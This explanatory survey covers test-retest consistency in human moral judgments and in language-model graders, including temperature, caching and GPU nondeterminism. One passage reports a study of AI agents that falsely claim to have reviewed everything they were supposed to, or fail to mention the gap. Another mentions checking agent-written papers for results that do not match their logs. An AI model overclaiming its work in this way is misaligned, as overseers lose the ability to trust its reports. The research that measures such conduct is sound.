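A person with entirely fixed priorities could produce this pattern. The statistical model behind the priority scores, called Bradley-Terry, turns the gap d between two patients into a probability of choosing the one with the higher score:

probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

The person chooses the higher-scoring patient 99.3% of the time when the gap is 5 and 87% of the time when it is 1.9. The weights are the same in both cases and only the gap differs, so the lower rate gives no reason to think that the person changed their mind.

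Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, repeated the experiment with many more people. They analysed 404 participants who gave valid responses in at least three of five sessions, spaced about two days apart on average. The patients had eight features, including past violent crimes and drinking before diagnosis, and six pairs again appeared twice per session. The paper's text defines response stability as the share of answers that deviate from the dominant one, but its formula and stated range of 0.5 to 1 make it the share that match. By the formula, instability averaged between 6% and 20% and was higher for pairs that involved more trade-offs.

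Keswani and colleagues then used a regression to predict stability. Predicted stability rose by 4.3 percentage points with each extra unit of difference between the patients' scores. People who based their decisions on many features were less stable. Stability was also lower when people took longer to respond, with predicted stability falling by about 8 points from a participant's fastest response to their slowest. The paper concludes that instability is not just random noise, because it is related to how people deliberate.

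Greater instability on difficult pairs doesn't rule out noise, because random disturbances change close calls far more often than clear ones. Part of the relationship may also be an artefact of how the researchers estimated each person's weights. They used that person's own answers, and random answers pull the estimates towards zero, which makes every pair look close. Random answers also make the features look more equally important, so inconsistency could produce the apparent complexity instead of resulting from it. Boerstler and colleagues avoided most of the first problem by rescaling everyone's weights to the same overall size, and they still found that people wavered on close calls.

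### Do changed verdicts change back?

A third pass is better than a second for distinguishing noise from a changed mind. If a person says "yes" to a case with a fixed probability p on each pass, two passes differ with probability 2p(1 − p). The probability that the verdict changes and then changes back (yes, no, yes or no, yes, no) is p²(1 − p) + p(1 − p)² = p(1 − p). With this kind of noise, half of all changed verdicts therefore change back on the next pass, on average, whatever the value of p. If people had changed their minds for good, very few verdicts would change back.

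Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, collected the three rounds of ratings this test needs. Participants read six sacrificial dilemmas, in which someone can save five people by causing the death of one, and rated whether the person should do it on a scale from 1 ("definitely should") to 7 ("definitely should not"), with "neither" at the midpoint. They rated the same dilemmas again after about a week and once more a week after that. The researchers changed the characters' names to make the repetition less obvious.

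Between the first two waves, the 288 participants changed 49% of their ratings, and 14% of ratings crossed the midpoint. The rate of these reversals ranged from 8% to 20% depending on the dilemma. The reversals were spread across many participants rather than concentrated in a few erratic ones, since 54% of participants reversed at least once and most of those did so on a single dilemma.

Participants who had reversed a rating between the first two waves were more likely to reverse it again between the second and third, with an odds ratio of 4.94. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong infer that changes did not generally persist, which counts against the idea that people had changed their minds for reasons. A rough estimate from the odds ratio and the overall reversal rate of 12% in the second interval is that about a third of the earlier reversals were undone, while about 9% of the other ratings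 reversed for the first time.

A third is much more than lasting changes of mind would produce, but less than the half expected from pure noise. Some of the shortfall comes from the midpoint, because a participant who moves to "neither" has not reversed, and some may come from people remembering their second answer. The estimate is approximate because the odds ratio comes from a model that adjusts for differences between people and dilemmas. The most natural reading is a mixture of much noise and some changes that lasted at least a week.

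Lasting changes need not come from reflection, and Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong found little sign that they did. Participants' scores for open-minded thinking did not predict who changed. Two other measures of a reflective style predicted reversals only weakly and in opposite directions, and one of the two questionnaires had poor internal consistency. When asked directly, about 16% of participants said they had changed their mind about at least one dilemma after thinking about it or discussing it. These people accounted for 17% of the changed ratings in the first interval and 19% of the reversals, so they changed their ratings hardly more than everyone else did. People are often poor judges of why they decide as they do, so these results don't rule out reconsideration, but they make it an unlikely explanation for most of the changes.

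The changes do not seem to come from growing confidence, as when a person who has seen a dilemma before moves from "probably" to "definitely". Among ratings that changed without touching or crossing the midpoint, only 45% became more extreme, about what chance would produce. Sacrificial dilemmas do not seem to be a special case. In *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time*, Rehren (2020) found that judgments about them were about as stable as answers to two general questionnaires on morality.

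The remaining possible explanation is passing circumstances, which the study did not measure. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong suggest that participants might have been tired, drunk or sitting beside a smelly bin in one wave but not in another, although they note that the evidence for each of these effects is mixed.

### Repeats within a session and across sessions

Researchers can separate some of these causes by repeating cases within a session and across sessions. A rater's mood and principles stay roughly the same within a session, so a difference between two verdicts on the same case mostly reflects minute-to-minute randomness. Between sessions on different days, the rater's mood also changes, and possibly their beliefs.

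Suppose 10% of verdicts differ between two passes in one session and 16% differ between sessions two days apart. The extra 6 points come from something that changed between the days. If the figure is still 16% after two weeks, the likely cause is a passing influence such as mood, because a person's mood on one day is usually only weakly related to their mood on another, whether the gap is two days or fourteen. If the figure has risen to 22%, lasting changes have probably been accumulating. But remembering earlier verdicts may make the within-session figure too low, which would exaggerate the change between days.

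Psychologists have a related concept called transient error, which persists through one sitting but not to the next. Coefficient alpha, their most common measure of a questionnaire's reliability (and a different statistic from Krippendorff's alpha), cannot detect it. *Recent Proposals to Estimate Transient Error Within the Classical Test Theory Tradition* explains that the coefficient cannot be used to examine consistency across occasions.

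The two kidney experiments with two repeats per session had the right design for this comparison, but their stability figures combine all the passes. Shuffling the patients and features also mixes order effects into those figures. A cleaner design would keep the order constant for some repeats.

The two papers also looked for lasting change by fitting a separate statistical model to each participant's answers in each session. If a person's priorities have not changed, the models should make similar predictions. In Study Two, Boerstler and colleagues compared the predictions for all 5.76 million possible pairs of patients. On average, models of the same person from two different sessions agreed on 79.6% of the pairs. Some disagreement is unavoidable with only 60 answers per session, so the researchers also fitted models to answers generated by a fixed rule. Those models agreed 88.6% of the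 time.

They treat the 9-point difference as evidence that people changed how they decided. But people make random errors and the rule made none, and those errors would make the fitted models differ even if a person's priorities stayed the same. A fairer benchmark would be a fixed rule that also gave the wrong answer on close calls about as often as the participants departed from their usual verdict.

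Keswani and colleagues have somewhat better evidence of change, because they looked at the time between sessions. Agreement between a participant's session models fell slightly as the interval grew (rho = −0.12; they call this correlation positive in the text, but its sign and the accompanying figure show a decline). Noise that is independent between sessions would not produce this decline. But the longest intervals always involve an early session, so participants still getting used to the task in the first session would produce the same pattern.

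Another test used a model trained on one session to predict answers in later ones. If a participant is merely noisy, the error rate should be high but steady. For the 153 participants who were least stable by both measures, the error rate rose with the number of questions since training in three of four comparisons. This supports some real drift, but one of those three models was trained on the fourth session and could be tested only on the fifth. Its predictions got worse within that one session of about 22 minutes, which seems more like fatigue than a change of moral outlook.

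### Heise's three-wave method for scores

When raters give scores instead of labels, correlations between three rounds of scoring can separate error from lasting change. The sociologist David Heise published the method in 1969. Valera's *Two Path Analytic Models of Test-Retest Reliability* illustrates it with a knowledge test that 74 adults took once before and twice after training in family planning.

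The method treats each score as the person's underlying opinion at that moment plus random error. Reliability, R, is the share of the variance in scores that comes from differences in underlying opinion. Stability, s, is the correlation between people's underlying opinions in two successive waves. If r12 is the correlation between the scores in waves 1 and 2, and so on, then:

r12 = R × s12

r23 = R × s23

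r13 = R × s12 × s23

Error weakens each correlation once, however long the interval, but change weakens r13 twice because it spans two intervals. Multiplying the first two equations and dividing by the third leaves only the reliability:

R = (r12 × r23) / r13

Suppose r12 and r23 are both 0.72 and r13 is 0.648. Reliability is 0.72 × 0.72 / 0.648, or 0.80. Stability is r13 / r23 over the first interval and r13 / r12 over the second, so both are 0.648 / 0.72, or 0.90. A researcher with only the first two waves would see a correlation of 0.72 and could not tell whether people scored erratically or changed their opinions.

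The result depends heavily on r13. With the other two correlations fixed at 0.72, it determines the whole division between error and change:

| Correlation between waves 1 and 3 | Reliability | Stability per interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.720 | 0.72 | 1.00 (all error) |
| 0.700 | 0.74 | 0.97 |
| 0.648 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| 0.600 | 0.86 | 0.83 |
| 0.518 | 1.00 | 0.72 (all change) |

The method assumes that reliability is the same in every wave and that the errors are unrelated to each other and to the underlying opinions. If someone remembers a careless score and repeats it, the errors are related. The method also assumes that opinion in wave 3 depends on wave 2 but not separately on wave 1, which rules out a tendency for people to drift back to where they started. *Stability of three-wave simplex estimates of reliability* shows that small violations of this last assumption can bias the reliability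 estimate badly, and that the estimate can vary widely from sample to sample, especially when stability is low.

What counts as change also depends on the interval between waves. If waves are a week apart, a bad mood that lasts a day is treated as error, but one that lasts a month looks like a change of opinion. Like a consistency ICC, the method also misses any shift that everyone shares.

Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong report correlations of 0.66 between the first two waves and 0.74 between the last two, but not the correlation between the first and third. Their data are public, so someone could calculate it. A correlation near 0.49 (0.66 × 0.74) would mean that nearly all the instability was lasting change, while a value near 0.66 would point mostly to error. However, the method assumes that participants did not become more consistent with practice, and the rise from 0.66 to 0.74 suggests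 that they may have.

### Practice and learning

About half of Keswani and colleagues' participants answered the repeated pairs fairly consistently. Over the sessions, these participants based their decisions on fewer features and relied more on the one that was already most important to them. The less consistent participants kept using many features.

People who simplify in this way may be mentally tired, in which case their early answers are the more considered ones. But people often work out what they want by choosing, and someone who has compared 200 pairs of patients may have discovered that only life expectancy matters to them. Keswani and colleagues point out that we can't tell from the choices alone whether someone is tired or has worked out what they want.

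Learning is easier to recognise when a task has written categories. In *How Annotation Trains Annotators*, Markiewicz, Bajcar and colleagues (2026) had 25 people label AI-written dialogues in which someone tries to influence a teenager. The annotators chose from 20 techniques, such as flattery or showing disappointment. Each labelled 30 dialogues, then about 174 others, and then the original 30 again from scratch.

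On average across the techniques, annotators kept 65% of their original labels. They used almost the same number of labels in both rounds (1,821 and 1,816), but the mix changed. Use of "liking", a vague category, fell by 25%, while use of "labeling", which the paper counts among the more specific and behavioural techniques, rose by 46%. Random noise would leave the total for each technique roughly unchanged, so a shift this large suggests that annotators were learning the scheme or at least adopting new habits. In the second round they also took less time per text (5.9 minutes instead of 6.6) and reported more certainty.

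But learning probably explains only a minority of the changes. The most common substitution, from "liking" to "labeling", occurred 15 times, and the three most common together occurred 36 times, while annotators dropped around 600 labels in total. Agreement between annotators also barely improved, as Krippendorff's alpha rose from 0.319 to 0.327. Agreement should have risen more if everyone had been converging on the correct reading of the definitions.

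Markiewicz and colleagues also tested whether the later labels were better. A language model matched the annotators' labels on the main set of dialogues slightly more closely when given 30 examples from the second round than when given examples from the first, scoring 0.536 instead of 0.521 on a measure of overlap. But the same annotators had labelled that main set after the first round, so the result shows that the later labels were closer to their settled habits, not that they were more accurate. The change may not have come from practice. After the first 30 dialogues, the researchers held a session to answer questions about the task, which could have shifted everyone's use of the categories at once.

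### Which verdict should count?

When a person's earlier and later choices conflict, an AI system could follow the earlier preference, the later one, some combination or neither. Keswani and colleagues argue that what it should do depends on why the person changed.

The later verdict is the better one to use if the person has since learned the categories, received relevant information or thought the matter through. An annotator who now understands the difference between two techniques, for example, would not want to restore their old labels. But preferring the latest verdict by default is risky, because people are also most tired or most practised at taking shortcuts when they judge the latest cases. The earlier verdict may then be the one based on everything on the page.

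If the change was noise, neither verdict deserves priority. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong compare a person who contradicts themselves to two equally competent people who disagree. Incompatible moral judgments about the same act in the same circumstances cannot both be correct, and the person usually has no independent way to tell which one is correct. *How Stable are Moral Judgments?* applies this to a hospital with one ventilator and several patients. If a bioethicist would probably choose a different patient a few days later for no new reason, it is hard to see why anyone should trust today's choice.

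This argument is strongest for judgments such as "he should not push the man off the bridge" and weaker for forced choices. Someone who thinks two patients have equally good claims but must pick one can pick A on Monday and B on Thursday without contradiction. Boerstler and colleagues raise this possibility, and add that the patients are not indifferent even if the person choosing is. A system that learned "A" from Monday's answer would treat an arbitrary pick as a principle. Letting people answer that the claims are equal would reveal some of these cases, but neither kidney experiment offered that option.

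In important cases, researchers could show people their two verdicts side by side and ask which one they stand by and why. Keswani and colleagues similarly suggest that designers point out inconsistencies to people and collect their reasons as well as their choices. People would then give a verdict with both earlier ones in view, and their reasons would show whether they had noticed something new or were choosing between two options that still seemed equally good. Their answers would not reveal what caused the original change, since being asked may itself prompt someone to reconsider.

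## How often does a model grader change its verdict on identical input?

When researchers run a model grader twice on the same input, the two verdicts differ between about 0.1% and more than 25% of the time, depending on the study. The same model can appear consistent in one study and inconsistent in another. In most of the studies, the grader judges which of two chatbot answers is better. Many studies take their cases from MT-Bench, a public set of 80 questions with follow-ups, for which people have already compared pairs of models' answers.

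### Choices at ordinary temperatures

Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, tested three open-weight models: Llama 3.1 70B, a version of DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B. Each model judged 761 MT-Bench comparisons three times at a temperature of 0.6 and could choose either answer or a tie. Krippendorff's alpha across the three runs was 0.27 for Llama, 0.51 for DeepSeek and 0.56 for Qwen.

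Qwen gave the same verdict on all three passes for only 61.3% of the comparisons. When the three verdicts are not all the same, at least two of the three pairs of passes disagree, so two passes disagreed on at least 26% of comparisons on average. The average could be as high as 39%, but only if Qwen gave three different verdicts on all the remaining comparisons.

The graders were more consistent on SummaC, a collection of news summaries, where they only had to classify each summary by whether it contradicted or misreported its article. Alpha was 0.33 for Llama, 0.63 for DeepSeek and 0.79 for Qwen. Adding ten worked examples or an instruction to think step by step to the prompt changed none of these values by more than 0.015.

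Haldar and Hockenmaier conclude that newer and larger models are more consistent. Size doesn't explain the results well, because Qwen3-32B was more consistent than Llama 3.1 70B with fewer than half as many parameters. Qwen is newer, but it is also trained to reason at length before it answers, and three models are too few to separate these explanations.

Yagubyan used a higher temperature, 1.0, and chose pairs of answers that were hard to separate. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o wrote the answers, and GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini graded them. The two graders' average minority shares were almost the same, at 13.3% and 13.9%. Each grader had a minority share above 20% on eight of the 29 questions, and those eight produced about three quarters of its dissenting verdicts. According to the per-question results, GPT-4o-mini never changed its verdict on 11 questions and GPT-4.1-mini on 14, although the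 paper's summary gives 8 and 10.

The per-question results also give a more exact estimate of pairwise disagreement than the averages allow. It comes to about 18% for both graders.

The two graders mostly changed their verdicts on different questions, so a case's margin depends on the grader as well as the case. Their minority shares correlate at only 0.11 across the 29 questions, and just two questions were above 20% for both, the number expected by chance. On one maths question, GPT-4o-mini split its verdicts 54 to 46, while GPT-4.1-mini gave the same verdict 50 times.

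Yagubyan sorts the questions by minority share into an easy group, which averages 2.9%, and a hard group, which averages 23.6%. Because the groups are defined by minority share, the gap between them can't show that difficulty causes inconsistency. The four questions labelled hard or ambiguous from the start are a better test, and their minority shares averaged only 5.5% for one grader and 5% for the other. Task type seems to matter somewhat. It explains 31% of the variation in minority share, while ten arbitrary groups would explain about 16% by chance. Coding questions were the least stable and knowledge and role-play questions were among the most stable, but each category has only two to four questions.

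The study has other weaknesses. Both graders are small models from one company, and because the answers were shuffled between passes, the minority shares include any order effects. The paper also uses "A" both for the answer shown first and for the one GPT-4o-mini wrote, which are not always the same after shuffling. It probably counted verdicts by answer, because counting by position would mean that both graders picked the second position 50 times out of 50 on one question and the first position every time on five others.

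### Seventeen graders at temperature zero

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, found much higher consistency. They retested 17 graders, including GPT-4o-mini and Claude Opus 4.6, on 2,391 MT-Bench comparisons and on 350 items from JudgeBench, where the labels reflect objective correctness instead of taste. Each grader made three to five passes. Test-retest reliability averaged 0.94 on MT-Bench (range 0.89 to 0.99) and 0.91 on JudgeBench (range 0.84 to 0.98).

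The researchers set the temperature to zero and switched off or limited reasoning in models that normally reason before answering. The results therefore show how much inconsistency remains after most of the deliberate randomness is removed, not how much occurs under ordinary sampling.

The paper's reliability figures look like raw agreement, although it calls them Krippendorff's alpha. If one of three verdicts on a case differs from the other two, the minority share is 1/3 and two of the three pairs disagree, so pairwise disagreement is twice the minority share. On JudgeBench, the model GLM-5 matched its own majority verdict 91.9% of the time, which leaves a minority share of 8.1%. Two passes therefore disagreed about 16% of the time and agreed about 84% of the time, and the paper gives the model's reliability as 0.840. If the two possible verdicts were equally common, alpha would be 1 −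 0.16/0.50, or 0.68. The other graders' figures fit the same pattern, so the paper's figures are not directly comparable to the alphas of 0.27 to 0.56 in *Rating Roulette*.

Retesting with the answers in a fixed order cannot detect order effects. Norman and colleagues measured these separately by presenting each pair of answers in both orders. Qwen 3 8B had the highest reliability on MT-Bench, at 0.992, yet swapping the answers changed its verdict on 19% of the comparisons there and 37% on JudgeBench.

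### Why the studies disagree

Ayyagari ran four graders ten times each at temperature zero, mostly on comparisons with a fixed reference answer. The cases came from two other public collections, Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2. Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, had GPT-4.1 repeat its verdicts on a newer version of Arena-Hard, also at temperature zero. The results are easier to compare as the percentage of verdicts that differ between two passes:

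| Study | Graders | Cases | Temperature | Verdicts that differ between two passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haldar and Hockenmaier | Qwen3-32B | 761 MT-Bench comparisons | 0.6 | 26% to 39% |
| Yagubyan | 2 small OpenAI models | 29 close pairs, order shuffled | 1.0 | About 18% |
| Norman and colleagues | 17 models | 2,391 MT-Bench comparisons | 0 | 1% to 11% |
| Norman and colleagues | 17 models | 350 JudgeBench items | 0 | 2% to 16% |
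| Ayyagari | 4 models | Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2 | 0 | 0.13% to 9.7% |
| Yorke | GPT-4.1 | 500 Arena-Hard prompts | 0 | 21.2% |

Temperature explains some of the gap. GPT-4o-mini changed about 18% of its verdicts in Yagubyan's study at temperature 1.0, but only 4% on MT-Bench and 10% on JudgeBench at temperature zero. The cases and prompts also differed, but when Yagubyan reran the original questions at temperature zero, GPT-4o-mini's minority share fell from 13.3% to 2.8%.

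That rerun also provides evidence about order effects. In Norman and colleagues' study, swapping the order of the answers changed 13% of GPT-4o-mini's verdicts on MT-Bench and 38% on JudgeBench. When the order is random, half of all pairs of passes have opposite orders, so effects of this size would add about 6 to 19 percentage points to pairwise disagreement. Setting the temperature to zero would not remove an order effect if the rerun also shuffled the answers, as the paper's description implies. The rerun's low figure of 2.8% therefore suggests that order effects were small for this grader on these 29 questions.

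Temperature can't be the only cause. Qwen was less consistent at 0.6 than the two OpenAI models were at 1.0. GPT-4.1, which was always run at temperature zero, changed 4.5% of its verdicts on MT-Bench, 11% on JudgeBench and 21% in Yorke's study. The remaining differences must come from the cases, the instructions or the way each study turns a reply into a verdict.

The rate probably depends partly on how close the compared answers are in quality. Many of Ayyagari's Arena-Hard comparisons were probably easy, because the reference answers came from the March 2023 version of GPT-4 and most of the competing models were far newer. The main grader, Gemini 2.5 Pro, changed only 4.9% of its verdicts overall, but about 40% on the items where it changed any verdict.

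In Norman and colleagues' study, 14 of the 17 graders were less consistent on JudgeBench, the harder collection, than on MT-Bench. The exceptions were Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, and the first two were also the most accurate graders on JudgeBench. Strong graders may stay consistent on harder material because they reliably detect errors, such as a subtle mistake in a maths answer, that weak graders catch only some of the time.

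Newer models were not generally more consistent. The two least consistent graders on MT-Bench were GPT-5.4-mini and MiniMax M2.7, both from March 2026, while GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.3 70B, both from 2024, were more consistent. This comparison may be unfair to models that normally reason, because the study restricted their reasoning.

An overall score can also hide most of the change. Rerunning Yorke's default setup changed the outcome on 106 of 500 prompts, but the overall score moved by only about one point because changes in opposite directions cancelled out. The grader may therefore be steady enough to show which of two models is better on average, but its inconsistency is a much bigger problem for a developer who uses each verdict to decide which answer goes into a training set.

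### How stored replies fake consistency

Researchers often want caching because it saves money and lets them resume an interrupted experiment without repeating finished work. In a retest, however, a cached reply repeats the earlier verdict, much as a human rater might from memory. This lowers the observed disagreement in proportion to the share of second-pass verdicts that come from the cache.

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports a test in which a language model called Luna judged 82 items twice with the cache bypassed. Luna changed its verdict on 11 of them (13.4%). The expected rate would have been 6.7% if half of the second verdicts had come from the cache, and zero if all of them had. With only 82 items, the true rate for fresh passes could plausibly be anywhere from 8% to 22%.

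Extra passes don't help if the replies are stored copies, since ten copies agree as perfectly as two. Comparing the full replies as well as the verdicts can help detect this. At temperature 1.0, a model is very unlikely to write the same long explanation word for word twice, so identical explanations point to stored replies. At temperature zero this check is much weaker, because fresh replies may also be identical. Prompt caching, which some providers offer, does not copy the verdict, because it stores the model's processing of the input but still generates a new reply.

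A very low figure can be hard to interpret. Ayyagari found that Claude Haiku 4.5 changed only 0.13% of its verdicts on Arena-Hard, while Norman and colleagues, who had disabled caching, found that it changed 6.5% on MT-Bench at the same temperature. Caching might explain part of the difference, since Ayyagari took no special step to prevent it. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed 5% to 10% of its verdicts on the same platform, which makes a platform-wide cache unlikely. Easier comparisons or the different reply format could also be responsible.

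Even fresh replies show only how consistent a grader is during the experiment. Norman and colleagues did all their work within five weeks and warn that hosted models can change without notice. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (Lin, 2026) requires evidence of test-retest reliability when researchers plan to use a model repeatedly as a tool, for example to classify texts, and a few calls made on one afternoon don't provide enough of it.

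### Repeated scores

Haldar and Hockenmaier also had their three graders score summaries from 1 to 5. DeepSeek and Qwen were fairly consistent about whether a summary was coherent and whether it matched the facts in its article. All three graders were very inconsistent about fluency, which covers grammar and style. Part of that result may come from how alpha is calculated, since it will be low if nearly all the summaries are fluent and get similar scores.

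In Yagubyan's study, repeated scoring of the same answer accounted for 45% of the variance in the two graders' pooled scores. The average scores of the two answers to a question differed by 0.19 points for one grader and 0.36 for the other, less than the 0.6-point standard deviation between repeats. If a developer scored each answer once, the difference between the two scores would have a standard deviation of about 0.85 points. Assuming normally distributed errors, the answer with the higher long-run average would score higher about 59% of the time with the first grader and 66% with the second.

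Yagubyan argues that a forced choice makes graders look more certain than their scores justify. That is possible, but the scores averaged above 9 out of 10, which left little room to separate two good answers. A direct comparison may reveal real differences that the scores do not show.

More recent models also change their scores. In *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models* (2026), each grader scored the same submission three times. Scores differed by an average of 2 percentage points for GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, 3 for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, 4 for GPT-6 Luna, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, and 5 for GLM-5.3 Flash. Gemini's scores often matched because it gave the maximum, so its average is weak evidence of how closely it would repeat a score in the middle of the scale.

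These differences matter because the study also measured whether projects improved after revision. In the third round, 51% of score changes were smaller than the grader's average difference between repeats. Larger changes aren't necessarily real improvements either. If repeated scores differ in a roughly normal pattern, about 57% of differences will fall below their average even when the project hasn't changed, which is only slightly more than the observed 51%. The share varied widely by grader. It was 76% for Gemini 3.8 Flash but 29% for GPT-6 Sol, so most of GPT-6 Sol's third-round changes were larger than its average difference between repeats.

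### Rubrics and rules of conduct

A rubric breaks a written standard into separate items, and the grader decides whether the work meets each one. Some graders are very consistent. In *SWE Atlas* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, Claude Opus 4.5 graded 30 answers to questions about software five times, using a total of 510 rubric items. All five verdicts matched on 99.2% of the items, and the average kappa between passes was 0.98.

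The wording of rubric items probably affects how often a grader changes its verdict. *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (2026) tested GPT-5 five times on items that two models had written for judging code changes. GPT-5 changed its verdict at least once on 2 of 100 items by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and on 9 of 100 by Qwen3-32B. The paper attributes these low rates to its instruction that each item should test one thing and make sense on its own. The difference between the two sets suggests that wording matters, but a gap at least this large would arise by chance about 6% of the time.

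Rubrics don't guarantee consistency, as Luna's 13.4% shows. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* tested Jev, a model that returns the probability that a response meets a rubric item, where a probability above 0.5 counts as "met". Over five passes on chemistry answers, Jev's probability usually moved a little, but its verdict changed on only about 3% of items, all with an average probability between 0.4 and 0.6. A movement of 0.02 can reverse the verdict at 0.49 but not at 0.90.

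A similar pattern appears when graders apply rules of conduct. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) examined 774 cases in which an AI agent had not reviewed everything it was supposed to. Claude Opus 4.8 judged each case eight times on identical input, deciding whether the agent had admitted the gap, failed to mention it or falsely claimed to have covered everything.

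All eight verdicts matched in 705 of 774 cases (91.1%). Across all cases, an average of 2.3% of verdicts differed from the majority. In the 69 cases without full agreement, the average was about two in eight. In 43 of those 69, the choice was between failing to mention the gap and making a false claim, which often depends on how the grader reads a vague sentence. For example, "I have reviewed the files" might imply all of them or only some. A rule that says which reading to use would remove some of the doubt.

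The overall rates of admission, omission and false claims each changed by less than one percentage point when the researchers resampled the verdicts. This source of error therefore does not undermine the study's general conclusions, but anyone who wanted to penalise an individual agent would still need to know whether its case was among the 69.

Small inconsistencies in grading matter most when one failed item can fail the whole submission. In *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked AI agents to write scientific papers and used GPT-6 Astra to check the papers for integrity, including whether the reported results matched the experiment logs. Under their strict standard, a submission passed only if it satisfied every item. They graded each item four times and averaged the results, which reduced the effect of a single stray verdict.

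Suppose a submission satisfies all 30 items of a rubric, and the grader wrongly marks each item as failed 2% of the time, with independent errors. If the submission must pass every item, a single grading pass will fail it with probability 1 − 0.98³⁰, or 45%. Lee and colleagues also report results under a looser standard that requires 90% of the items. Under that standard, the submission would fail only about 0.3% of the time, because the grader would have to make at least four errors in one pass.

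## Does setting the temperature to zero make a model grader consistent?

In Yorke's study, GPT-4.1 changed 21% of its verdicts on a second run at temperature zero, the setting that should remove randomness from a model's choice of words. Lowering the temperature does make graders more consistent, often by a lot. But it affects only the last step of the computation, in which the software picks the next word from a list of scored candidates. The scores can still differ slightly between runs, and in a close case that can change the verdict.

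### What temperature does to a one-word verdict

At each step, a language model gives every candidate for the next word a score. (The candidates are really tokens, which are words or parts of words.) The software divides each score by the temperature T and converts the results into probabilities:

probability of word i = e^(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ/T)

Here zᵢ is the score of word i, and the sum runs over all the candidates. If the only serious candidates are "hateful" and "acceptable", the probabilities depend only on the gap d between their two scores:

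probability of the favoured verdict = 1 / (1 + e^(−d/T))

This is the formula from the kidney experiments with the gap divided by the temperature, so halving the temperature has the same effect as doubling the gap.

Suppose a grader must answer in one word whether the comment about the holiday-home town is hateful, and "hateful" scores 0.4 higher than "acceptable". At temperature 1, the grader answers "hateful" with probability 0.60. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 widens the effective gap to 0.8 and raises the probability to 0.69. At 0.1, the effective gap is 4 and the probability is 0.98. The chance that two passes disagree is 48% at temperature 1, 43% at 0.5 and 4% at 0.1.

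| Gap between the two scores | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 0.1 | Temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.60 | 1 |
| 0.4 | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.98 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.98 | Over 0.999 | 1 |

The formula doesn't work at a temperature of exactly zero because it would require dividing by zero. Software instead takes the highest-scoring word every time, which is called greedy decoding. A temperature of 0.1 doesn't reliably give the same result when the top two scores are very close. If they differ by 0.04, two passes at 0.1 still disagree 48% of the time.

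### When the grader reasons first

Many graders write out their reasoning before the verdict, so the software has to pick every word of that reasoning as well. The reasoning may leave little doubt about the verdict, in which case most of the randomness enters in the wording of the reasoning. If the reasoning about the comment opens with the recent immigrants in the district, it will probably end in "hateful", whereas an opening about the dispute over holiday homes will probably lead to "acceptable".

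Small departures add up over a long reply. If a grader has a 99.5% chance of picking the top-scoring word at each of 200 steps, it will pick it at every step only 37% of the time. Most departures will be harmless synonyms, but it is hard to predict which ones will change the verdict.

Lowering the temperature can even change which verdict the grader gives most often. Suppose the reasoning can open with one of three words. At temperature 1, the first has a probability of 0.4 and always leads to "hateful", while the other two have a probability of 0.3 each and always lead to "acceptable". The grader therefore answers "acceptable" 60% of the time. At 0.5 it does so 53% of the time, which makes it slightly less consistent. At 0.1 it answers "hateful" 90% of the time, and at zero it always does, because greedy decoding picks the most likely opening even though the other two have a higher combined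 probability at temperature 1.

The evidence on whether written reasoning makes graders less consistent is mixed. Yagubyan's main prompt asked for only a label. A second prompt, tested on ten of the questions, told the graders to think step by step first, and it generally made them less consistent. However, the two prompts also differed in other wording, and the same kind of instruction made almost no difference in Haldar and Hockenmaier's study.

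Users can't always choose the temperature. OpenAI's 2024 documentation for o1-preview, its first reasoning model, listed the temperature as fixed at 1. A developer who uses a model with that restriction as a grader has to accept ordinary sampling.

### Why identical calls can differ at temperature zero

Greedy decoding always gives the same reply if the model's token scores are the same each time. On a hosted system they often differ, partly because computers store numbers with limited precision and round after each addition. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,230, 4 and 4. If it adds from left to right, 1,230 + 4 is 1,234, which rounds to 1,230, and adding the second 4 gives 1,230 again. If it adds the two 4s first, 1,230 + 8 is 1,238, which rounds to 1,240. A language model adds many numbers to produce each token score, so adding them in a different order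 can change the score slightly.

The best-known account of why the order changes is *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, which Horace He and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab published in September 2025. They shuffled and added the same eight numbers 10,000 times and got 102 different totals, although the exact sum is zero.

The routines that a language model uses to produce text on a graphics processor (GPU) generally add numbers in a fixed order, provided that the workload is the same. The order matters because a GPU does thousands of calculations at once, and if it added the results in whatever order they finished, the total could differ every time. Many engineers blame this effect for inconsistent output, but Thinking Machines Lab shows that it mostly doesn't happen. When He and colleagues multiplied the same two matrices on a GPU 1,000 times, the results were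 identical to the last digit.

A shared server groups requests that arrive at about the same time into a batch and processes them together, which is much more efficient than handling them one by one. The size of the batch depends on the server's workload, which is rarely the same twice. To run quickly, the GPU routines break long sums into pieces, and the way they divide a sum depends partly on the batch size. The moderator's comment might share a batch with three other requests on the first call and forty on the second, so the GPU adds the same numbers in a different order. This changes only the rounding, and the other users' text does not enter the grader's input. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) notes that a server can be deterministic for a given batch and still give one user different results, because the user doesn't control which batch a request joins.

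*LLM-42* (2026) describes how these tiny differences then spread through the layers of the model and from one word to the next. They usually don't change the text, because the same word still scores highest. But when the top two words have almost equal scores, a rounding difference can reverse their order, and the rest of the text may then be completely different, because each word depends on the ones before it. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) lists model graders among the systems whose users wrongly assume that greedy decoding is reproducible.

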